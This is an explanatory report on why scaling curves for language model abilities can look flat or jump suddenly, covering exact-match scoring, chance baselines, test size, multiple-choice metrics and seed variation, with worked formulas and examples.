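# How metrics, prompt formats and chance baselines can make AI abilities look flat as models scale

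## How scaling curves are measured and what counts as non-scaling

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its *scale* is the number of its adjustable parameters, the amount of text it learns from, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers produce a scaling curve by testing comparable models of different scale and plotting their scores. Many of these curves rise, but others stay flat over a long stretch or even fall, and people who doubt that larger models become more capable cite those as evidence. But scores also depend on how the models are tested. A badly worded prompt or a strict marking rule can keep scores flat while the underlying ability grows.

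### Tokens, likelihood and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example of "the cat jumped on the", a phrase that greatly narrows down the next word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

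The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it. The logarithm of that product is the log-likelihood. Flip its sign, divide by the number of tokens n, and you have the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

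Kaplan's team trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}, \quad N_c \approx 8.8\times10^{13}$$

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Ten times the parameters multiplies it by about 0.84. Similar laws hold for training data and for computation, and some of the trends run over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the form that researchers now use most, with D for the number of training tokens:

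$$L(N,D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that the constant e is the loss of an ideal model. No model can remove this loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite sample. The smooth power-law decline is an observed regularity, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says that the reason for it is still unclear.

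A smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee a smooth curve for any particular task. The loss is an average over all the text in the test set, and an ability may matter for very few of its tokens. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern worked out that a model that always picks the right pronoun for a person has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character below that of a model that guesses between "he" and "she". A model could therefore gain a grammatical skill suddenly with little change in the loss curve.

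Task scores change much less regularly with scale than loss does. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a 2022 example in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The largest of these models is more than 13 times the size of the next, so the figures can't show how sudden the rise was. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that a well-chosen metric reduces the irregularity but does not remove it.

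### From a test item to a point on the curve

In an invented example, a small model and a larger one take an arithmetic test that includes the item "What is 47 × 86?", with the reference answer 4042. Every step in producing the scaling curve can lose information.

1. Prompt. The harness, which is the software that runs the test, wraps the question in an instruction and perhaps puts a few solved examples in front of it. Testers call these few-shot examples; a zero-shot prompt has none. If the wording throws a model off, an ability that it has may never come into play.

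2. Probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and therefore to each possible answer. Suppose that the small model gives "4042" a probability of 0.0004 and the larger one gives it 0.04. The log-likelihood of the right answer has gone from −7.8 to −3.2, a hundredfold improvement in probability, and so far nothing has hidden it.

3. Output. The harness turns the probabilities into one piece of text, most simply by taking the likeliest token each time. The small model produces "400" and the larger one "4142". The probabilities are now gone, unless somebody saved them. A limit on the length of the output can also cut an answer off before it is complete.

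4. Extraction. A program searches the output for the answer, for instance by taking the last number in it. That rule would turn "4042, or roughly 4000" into 4000.

5. Scoring. Under exact match, an answer gets 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Both models get 0, although the larger one had three of the four digits right. A mistake in the answer key does its damage here too, since a correct answer then scores 0.

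6. Averaging. The item scores become one percentage. With few items that percentage is mostly noise: one task that comes up below has only 32, and on a test of that size a model with a true success rate of 25% will usually land somewhere between 10% and 40%. Averages can also cancel out real movement. Berti and colleagues describe cases where easy and hard questions follow opposite curves, one dipping while the other rises, and the total looks stagnant.

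7. Plotting. Someone decides which models go on the plot and what the horizontal axis measures. Chinchilla, a model from 2022, has a quarter of the parameters of the older model Gopher but took about as much computation to train. The two sit side by side on one axis and far apart on the other.

Many multiple-choice tests skip the written output and compare the probabilities of the options directly. The score then records only which option was most probable, not by how much. A *finer measure* keeps some of the information that the usual procedure discards, either by reading the probabilities at step 2 or by giving partial credit at step 5.

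### Flat, inverse, U-shaped and emergent curves

This table shows invented scores for five models with between 0.1 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Each score is the percentage of correct answers on a four-option test, where blind guessing gets 25%.

| Curve | 0.1 bn | 1 bn | 10 bn | 100 bn | 1,000 bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (for comparison) | 27 | 36 | 47 | 59 | 70 |
| Flat | 25 | 26 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
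| Inverse | 52 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 29 |
| U-shaped | 50 | 41 | 33 | 45 | 66 |
| Emergent | 25 | 24 | 26 | 27 | 68 |

A flat curve shows no measurable improvement over its whole range, and a plateau is a flat stretch of any curve. An inverse curve falls as scale grows. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks that produce inverse curves. A U-shaped curve falls and then rises.

The standard definition of emergence comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a plot, the score stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above random. The evidence for an emergent ability is a score rather than the ability itself, and whether the choice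 of metric produces the jumps became the central dispute in the field.

Without the last column of the table, the emergent row would look the same as the flat one, and without the last two, the U-shaped row would look like an inverse curve. This happened with real models on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance at its largest size when the prompt held one solved example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Then PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model of the same general design, scored above chance. Wei and colleagues present the case as a warning against reading too much into a negative result.

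The shape of a scaling curve can also depend on factors other than scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used the same task, CommonsenseQA, and models trained on the same text. As scale increased, scores rose steadily in one study but went up and down in the other. The studies differed in details such as model architecture, task formatting and the number of answer choices. On another task, BoolQ, one study's curve showed no trend because its models' losses were too similar.

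### BIG-bench

Many of the disputed curves come from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues released it in 2022 with the paper *Beyond the Imitation Game*. The tasks cover topics from linguistics and mathematics to social bias and software development. The organisers tested models with between millions and hundreds of billions of parameters. Tasks where performance improved gradually tended to draw on knowledge or memorisation, while tasks with a sudden "breakthrough" often involved several steps or, in the organisers' words, "brittle metrics".

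Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how performance changed with scale. They classed 58 as improving smoothly, 67 as emergent, 45 as flat and 5 as getting worse. The other 35 fit none of these groups, some because they had too few examples and some because their scores beat chance but did not correlate with scale. The flat tasks include sudoku, multistep arithmetic and finding checkmate in one move.

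I would not treat the 45 flat tasks as a reliable list of what scale can't do. They were sorted by eye, the models date from 2022, and the organisers deliberately collected tasks they believed were out of reach, so many scores at chance are to be expected. Some of the tasks also suit a text model badly. Of the 13 tagged as visual reasoning, 8 were flat. Factors other than size also moved tasks out of the flat group, since PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not.

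### What a flat curve would count against

The weak form of the scaling hypothesis is that loss and average ability improve predictably with scale. The strong form is that scale is enough for nearly every ability, given an architecture that can make use of it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* states a strong form, in which training ever larger networks leads to ever more sophisticated behaviour. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define the two forms slightly differently. Their weak form covers only the power law for loss, and their strong form holds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls.

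The weak form can still hold if one task's curve is flat because the ability really is flat. One stalled task out of 204 hardly moves the average, and the loss can keep falling as before. The evidence would count against the weak form only if the loss stopped following its curve or a large share of tasks stalled together.

A flat curve counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that scale will bring nearly every ability. A defender can always reply that the ability will appear at a larger scale, and for Word in Context that reply would have been correct. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that a hypothesis can't be falsified if it never names the abilities to come or the scale at which they will come. That seems right as far as strict refutation goes, but a flat curve can still make the strong form less likely, and the wider the range of scale it covers, the less likely it makes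 it.

All of this assumed that the ability was flat. Wei and colleagues tested that on six emergent BIG-bench tasks by measuring the loss on the correct answers at scales where the scores were still close to random. If the loss had also been flat, the models would not have been getting better. It improved on all six tasks, so the models were making progress that the scores did not show.

Three of the six tasks were multiple choice, however, and on those the loss fell for the wrong answers as well as the right ones, because the larger models were giving less extreme probabilities overall. The losses for right and wrong answers diverged only at about the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply, so on these three tasks the models may have had no growing ability to tell them apart until then. (One of the three is the 32-item task on logical arguments.) A finer measure can therefore improve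 when the ability doesn't, and a score can stay flat while the ability grows, so each plateau has to be examined separately.

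## Exact-match scoring of answers with many parts

Under exact match, an answer with nineteen correct tokens out of twenty scores zero, the same as gibberish. On a test with long answers, a model can therefore get steadily better at producing each token while its score stays at zero. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) expressed this as a formula and tested it. They wanted to explain the sudden jumps that researchers call emergent abilities, but the formula also covers the plateau before a jump, because both are part of the same curve.

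### How gains per token disappear

Suppose that a model's loss on the tokens of the right answer follows a power law in the number of parameters N. To keep L free for the length of the answer, write the loss as ℓ:

$$\ell(N) = (c/N)^{a}$$

Here c and a are positive constants. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives a typical probability p for one token:

$$p = e^{-\ell(N)} = \exp\left(-(c/N)^{a}\right)$$

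As N grows, p climbs smoothly towards 1. Exact match gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If each token is right with probability p, whatever happens to the others, the probabilities multiply:

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = \exp\left(-L\,(c/N)^{a}\right)$$

As a finer measure, Schaeffer and colleagues used edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the reference answer. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected distance is about L(1 − p) if we ignore outputs of the wrong length. In the earlier example with the reference answer 4042, the small model's "400" is two edits away, counted in digits, and the larger model's "4142" is one.

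| Probability p of each token | Exact match, L = 1 | Exact match, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 20 | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 16.8% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 0.2 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes an average of four wrong tokens from a 20-token answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase takes exact match from about one in a million to about one in 1,250, a change too small to see on an ordinary plot, while the second takes it to 12%. On long tasks, the chances of getting each step right multiply in the same way.

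The three-digit addition scores from the previous section (1%, 8% and 80%) look much less dramatic after this correction. If the answer has three digits, all equally hard, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling of the parameters between the first two models and about 13 points per doubling between the last two. Progress per digit therefore slowed slightly over the interval where the exact-match score appears to rise suddenly.

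The formula explains plateaus more easily than jumps. On a plot with a logarithmic horizontal axis, longer answers shift the exact-match curve to the right, by a factor of L^(1/a) in parameters, without changing its shape. If a is 0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to reach the same score on 5-token answers as on single tokens, and 400 times as many on 20-token answers. A family of models large enough to show the rise on short answers may show only the flat beginning of the curve on long ones.

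How steeply the curve rises depends only on the exponent a. If a is 0.5, exact match goes from 10% to 90% when the number of parameters grows about 480-fold. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's team found for the loss on general text, the same rise would take more than a 10^17-fold increase. The formula therefore produces a jump only if the loss on the answer tokens falls much faster than the loss on general text, and researchers have to measure whether it does. Schaeffer's team chose the power law only as an illustration.

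### GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision models

The first test used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer's team gave them two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on both tasks jumped as the models grew when the answer had four or five digits. When the team scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. As the formula predicts, exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it. When the team generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

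Berti and colleagues dispute that the jumps disappeared. They see irregularities in the edit-distance curves at several answer lengths, and they note that Schaeffer's team give no error bounds or statistical tests for the match between formula and data. They also object to the plot with the extra test questions because its logarithmic vertical axis makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look like one more modest step.

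They are right that this rise is large, and anyone who uses the models would notice it. It is unclear whether the rise is sudden, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next one and the team had no model in between. The same gap weakens the case that the improvement is smooth, since a curve through four points could miss a sharp bend. The test does establish that the smaller models were getting better at arithmetic while their exact-match scores on an ordinary test set barely improved.

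For the second test, Schaeffer's team analysed the published BIG-bench results using an emergence score from the BIG-bench paper. The score divides the gap between the highest and lowest result by the typical change in result from one model to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-bench tasks showed possible emergence. The team also analysed a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergence, had labelled by hand. Those abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under either exact match or an all-or-nothing grade for multiple choice.

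The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it has to be compared with the two metrics' share of all BIG-bench results. If they scored most of the tasks, most of the jumps would fall under them even if metrics had nothing to do with jumps. The other 8% of jumps appeared under two other metrics. This does not show that those jumps survived a change of metric, although *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reads the figure that way.

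The emergence score can understate a jump when there are few models. Berti and colleagues imagine four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5 because the typical step between so few models is itself large. Chance may also produce some of the jumps on the list. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 possible combinations, and among that many a few curves will jump by accident.

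A direct comparison gives stronger evidence than a count. BIG-bench included the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models, so Schaeffer's team could rescore them. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, a finer measure of the probabilities given to the options. Berti and colleagues point out that one of the three tasks, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original grade.

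The third test ran the argument backwards. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in vision models, so Schaeffer's team set out to manufacture some:

- They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The team then counted only the images whose error lay below a cutoff, and the new score shot up at a certain size.
- They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but when a model had to classify several in a row without a mistake to get any credit, the curve jumped.
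- They repeated the trick with an older type of network on handwritten digits, with the same result.

This proves that a metric can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but it can't prove that metrics created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer's team became more careful about that claim. In their May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that language models may well have other emergent abilities that are real.

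### Success rates too small to register

Even a suitable metric can't show a success rate that is too low for the size of the test. A test with n items can only give scores in steps of 1/n, and a model with a true success rate of q fails every item with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is 0.5% and the test has 100 items, that probability is 0.995^100, or about 61%. So a model that solves one problem in 200 will more often than not score zero, the same as a model that can't solve any.

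One can also turn the calculation round and ask what a score of zero rules out. The largest success rate that still has a 5% chance of producing n failures in a row satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model gets none of n items right, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 3% for 100 items and about 9% for a 32-item task.

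A model can get about five out of six tokens right and still plausibly score zero on 100 questions with 20-token answers. If each token is correct with probability p = 0.84, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p^20, or about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, a tester would need about 3,750 questions for a model with p = 0.7 and more than 3 million for one with p = 0.5.

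Writing that many questions is rarely practical, but one can ask the same question many times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called PassUntil based on this idea. For each question, the model samples answers one at a time until r of them have passed the test. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. In practice r is 1 or 2, and sampling stops after some large number of attempts, such as 100,000.

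Hu and colleagues give two reasons not to simply multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the reference answer. A question may have several correct answers, as programming problems nearly always do. A model can also produce the same answer as different sequences of tokens. GPT-4, for example, can write "123" as one, two or three tokens.

The estimate is biased upward, which matters for weak models. With r = 1, an early lucky success raises it so much that a model with a true rate of 0.1% on a question gets an estimate of about 0.7% on average. A larger r reduces the bias but requires more attempts.

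Hu's team trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. They expected the success rate to follow exp(−cN^(−α)), which is the formula of Schaeffer's team with the answer's length included in c. If so, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N should give a straight line. It did on three tasks, down to success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero.

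The researchers then used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it. One of the tasks was HumanEval, a set of problems in which the model has to write a working Python function.

| Task and series of models | Measured success rate | Prediction, one curve for the whole task | Prediction, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
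| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu's team highlight the first row, where fitting each question separately gave an error of 0.05%, the best of four results. The same method was about 3% off on HumanEval with the other series and 19% off on Emoji Movie, where the model guesses a film from emojis. The extrapolation is also short, because the target model is only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for the prediction. Still, BIG-bench's organisers had listed Emoji Movie as a task with a sudden breakthrough, and here performance improved steadily in models that solve it less than 0.3% of the time.

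Eight other BIG-bench tasks require the model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models did not succeed once in 100,000 attempts, so their part of the curve is missing.

Answers with many parts do not easily explain why a success rate would grow faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step of a task follows the formula at its own speed, the success rate for the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the slowest-improving steps limit it. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving the task, and that a fast-improving one overtakes the others at some size. Their only evidence is that a curve with two mechanisms fits the data better, a check they themselves call superficial.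 If they are right, a forecast based on accurately measured success rates in small models can still be far too low.

PassUntil also needs a task on which blind guessing never works. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses hide the small improvements. The team had to remove some films from Emoji Movie because their titles were ordinary words like "it", which a model might produce by accident.

OpenAI had tried a forecast of this kind on a far larger model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company registered its predictions for GPT-4 on HumanEval before training was complete, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It predicted the mean logarithm of the pass rate, for which it found an approximate power law in training computation C:

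$$-\,\text{mean}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Taking the logarithm of the pass rate undoes the multiplication. If the pass rate is p^L, its negative logarithm is L times the loss, so it follows a power law if the loss does. The logarithm also gives more weight to progress on hard problems. If a model solves one problem 0.1% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the first rate rises to 1%, the ordinary average rises only from 5.05% to 5.5%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to a pass rate gives a rise from 1% to 3.2%.

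OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty for the smaller models. The report plots the prediction for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The choice of problems limits what the forecast can show about plateaus. The logarithm of a pass rate is undefined at zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once within a large number of attempts. This excluded the problems on which small models look flat. OpenAI suspected that the law also holds for those problems, but the forecast could not test this. The forecast also does not directly give GPT-4's commonly quoted HumanEval score of 67%, which is an ordinary average over all the problems.

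*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the law to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and adds a constant for errors that no amount of computation removes. More attempts make small success rates easier to detect. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% on every question passes 0.5% of a test with one attempt per question and 39% with 100. In the paper's fits, the exponent and multiplier of the law both rise with k, so the steepness of the same models' curve can depend on how many attempts the tester allows. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, a version of the law with separate terms for parameters and training tokens fitted the existing models more closely than one based on computation alone.

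### When the average token misleads

The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be correct, independently of the others. Schaeffer's team admit in a footnote that tokens are not independent, but argue that the results still match reasonably well.

For a single question, multiplying the token probabilities is correct by definition, as long as each one is conditional on the tokens before it. But when p varies between the questions in a test, applying the formula to the average p underestimates the exact-match score. Suppose a model has a p of 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.41 on the other half, and each answer has 20 tokens. The average p is 0.70, for which the formula predicts a score of 0.08%. The real score would be 41%, because the model gets 82% of the easy half right.

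The approximation for edit distance, L(1 − p), is less reliable. Once a model writes a wrong token, the tokens after it depend on the mistake, and the actual edit distance may no longer be close to L(1 − p).

Differences between positions within an answer have the opposite effect, and they can make partial credit misleading. In multiplication, for example, the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 47 × 86 ends in 2 because 7 × 6 does. Rounding the two numbers usually gives the first digit, or something close to it. The middle digits require working out the partial products and carrying. The larger model in the earlier example wrote 4142 instead of 4042, getting only a middle digit wrong.

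Suppose that a series of models starts out guessing all four digits, with a 10% chance on each, and later gets both end digits right every time while still guessing the middle two. Average accuracy per digit has risen from 10% to 55%, but the exact-match score is only 1%, and the latest model still can't multiply. Anyone who looked only at average accuracy per digit would wrongly conclude that the plateau was spurious. Scoring each position separately avoids this mistake. Exact-match accuracy can't exceed the accuracy at the worst position, so if the middle digits stay at 10% from one model to the next, the ability to multiply really is flat.

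Edit distance also ignores the size of a numerical error. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An output of 2724 is one edit away from the right answer but off by 7,000, while 9700 is two edits away but off by 24. Which output deserves more credit depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

A partly correct answer often deserves no credit. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an accountant has no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five. Hu and colleagues reject the explanation by metrics because people care about exact match, and a smooth curve under another metric does not explain why exact match suddenly rises. They overstate the point a little, since p^L does explain how a smooth rise in p produces a steep rise in exact match. But they are right that a finer measure does not replace the score that users need. If exact match is flat at zero, the models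 are useless for that task at those sizes, even if edit distance shows that larger ones will probably succeed.

Some jumps also remain when the metric gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues list several from the 2022 paper on emergence, including French-to-English translation and a task about chemical elements. The translation case is doubtful because Schaeffer's team show that BLEU, the usual metric for translation, is itself a sharp metric. BLEU checks how many sequences of up to four words the output shares with a reference translation. It multiplies together the scores for each sequence length, so an output that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores zero, and so does a perfect translation that is only three words long.

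A better counterexample in the survey comes from Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and tested how many of the facts a model learned. As either model size or the share of biographies increased, the models went abruptly from learning almost nothing to learning a great deal. The jump also appeared in the loss. In such cases p^L is still the right formula, but p does not rise smoothly, and the plateau before the jump is real.

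### Identical training, different results

Nearly all scaling curves plot a single training run at each size, so they rest on the assumption, also made in this report so far, that a model of a given size has one fixed ability. But a training run also depends on its seed, a number that determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao's team trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

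In the main experiment, transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Transformers can learn to do this when they are given position markers and the digits of the answer are in reverse order. The team trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, most models either solved the longer sums or failed almost completely. With the same data and settings, performance could rise almost in a straight line as models grew for one random seed, but stay flat and then jump for another.

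The most common result at each size also jumped, but the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy grew gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. On this account, the jump in a single curve is real, because that particular model went from failing to succeeding, but the probability of success changes smoothly with size.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had produced the two clusters by taking the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaging those losses over the test. The clusters remained under this measure, which has no cutoff. The check does not fully answer Schaeffer's team, because a measure based on the single worst token is continuous but far from linear. But an average over all tokens would have been worse, because errors were so rare that it would have hidden the failures.

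The stronger evidence comes from a test with ordinary loss. The team took two small language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset their final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 runs of the smaller model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it failed to produce answers in the required form, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on the exam also split into clusters, and a statistical test put the probability of this happening by chance below 0.1%. The loss on the training data did not split, so runs can differ sharply on one task even when their general loss is smooth.

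This gives reason to doubt that a finer measure will always turn a jump into a smooth, predictable curve, though it doesn't change the arithmetic of p^L or the finding that exact match hid progress in GPT-3. Flat curves may also result from unlucky training runs. If one model is trained at each of three sizes, and each run has a 30% chance of success, all three will fail about a third of the time. The curve will then look flat even though the models were large enough to learn the task.

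Some models were too small to succeed. In a second task, which required counting from one number to another, single-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer sequences with every seed, however wide they were. Some runs with more layers succeeded. The single-layer models had therefore reached a real plateau over width, which a single curve would not have distinguished from bad luck. On the same task, average accuracy also fell and then rose as models became wider. It dipped because fewer runs succeeded for a time, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

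It is unknown how far this carries over to large language models. The addition and counting models were tiny, and resetting two layers of a trained model only approximates retraining it from scratch. Berti and colleagues also describe work by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. The probability of success could be changing gradually, or individual models could have sharp transitions at different sizes, which would blur when averaged over models with different designs and training data. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating a large training run many times, and even one run at that size is expensive.

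## Multiple choice, wrong options and answer letters

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of long answers because the model only has to pick one of a few options, but flat curves are still common on them for two other reasons. The model gets the point only if it assigns the right option a higher probability than every wrong one, so the score also depends on how probable the wrong options are. Many tests also ask for the option's letter, which takes a separate skill from knowing the answer.

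### From log-likelihood to accuracy

For a question with four options, the harness computes the log-likelihood of each option as a continuation of the prompt and turns these four numbers into a score in three steps.

1. Probability. Undoing the logarithm gives p(i), the probability of option i among all the text that the model could produce next.

2. Share. Dividing by the total for the listed options gives the share of option i:

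$$s(i) = \frac{p(i)}{\sum_j p(j)}$$

3. Top option. The question scores 1 if the right option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these scores.

The first step loses no information. The second discards how likely the options are compared with all other text, and the third discards the margin between the right option and the most likely wrong one. With four options, a right option with a share above one half always earns the point, and one with a share below one quarter never does. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining share is split among the wrong options. A right option with a share of 0.4 earns the point if the other three have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5.

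In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link between scores and scale. They tested five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the score with training computation across the models in a family, including snapshots saved during training. A correlation of 1 would mean that more computation always gave a higher score.

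One of the benchmarks was ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. About 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by the log-likelihood of the right option. Only about 40% did when scored by the right option's share of the probability among the options, and fewer still when scored by accuracy. The Brier score did about as well as the share. The measures ranked in nearly the same order on most benchmarks and in most model families.

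Part of the last drop occurs because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that a fraction q of the models get the question right, and that these are the models with the most computation. The rank correlation is then about √(3q(1−q)), which exceeds 0.75 only if q is between one quarter and three quarters. A question that only the top fifth of the models can answer therefore misses the cutoff, even though scale predicts the result perfectly. The larger drop, from 90% to 40%, comes from changes in the probabilities of the wrong options. The restriction to 0 or 1 can't explain it, because the share is a continuous quantity.

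Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these changes don't cancel out over a whole test. If some probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of the two was close in probability to the right option, so increases and decreases have unequal effects. Forecasting accuracy would require forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. That may be possible, because right and wrong options tend to become more likely together. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

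### When every option becomes likelier

In this invented example, four models of increasing size answer the same question. Each model assigns almost all of its probability to the correct answer and one of the three wrong options, the distractor.

| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of distractor | Log-likelihood of right option | Share of right option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
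| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −3.9 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −2.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −2.3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −1.6 | 0.53 | 1 |

The scores plateau and then jump, and the plateau is genuine as far as the ability to tell the right answer from the wrong one is concerned. Between model 1 and model 3, the right option became five times as likely, but so did the distractor. The models got better at predicting what an answer to this question looks like, but no better at telling which answer was right. Someone who saw only the log-likelihoods would report steady progress and call the plateau spurious.

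Accuracy can also hide progress. If the distractor had stayed at 0.12 in the first three models, the right option's share would have risen from 0.14 to 0.33 and then to 0.45, but accuracy would still have been 0 for all three.

So a rising log-likelihood is not enough to show that a flat accuracy curve is an artifact. The analysis must also include the wrong options, for instance by subtracting the log-likelihood of the most likely wrong option from that of the right one. In the table, this difference is −0.41 for the first three models and +0.11 for the fourth. Wei's team found the same problem on BIG-bench, where the loss fell for both right and wrong answers.

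### Letters and cloze

The questions so far have been in what testers call the cloze format. The prompt contains the question but not the options, and the harness separately computes the probability of each option's text following the question. In the letter format, the prompt shows all the options with letter labels, and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters.

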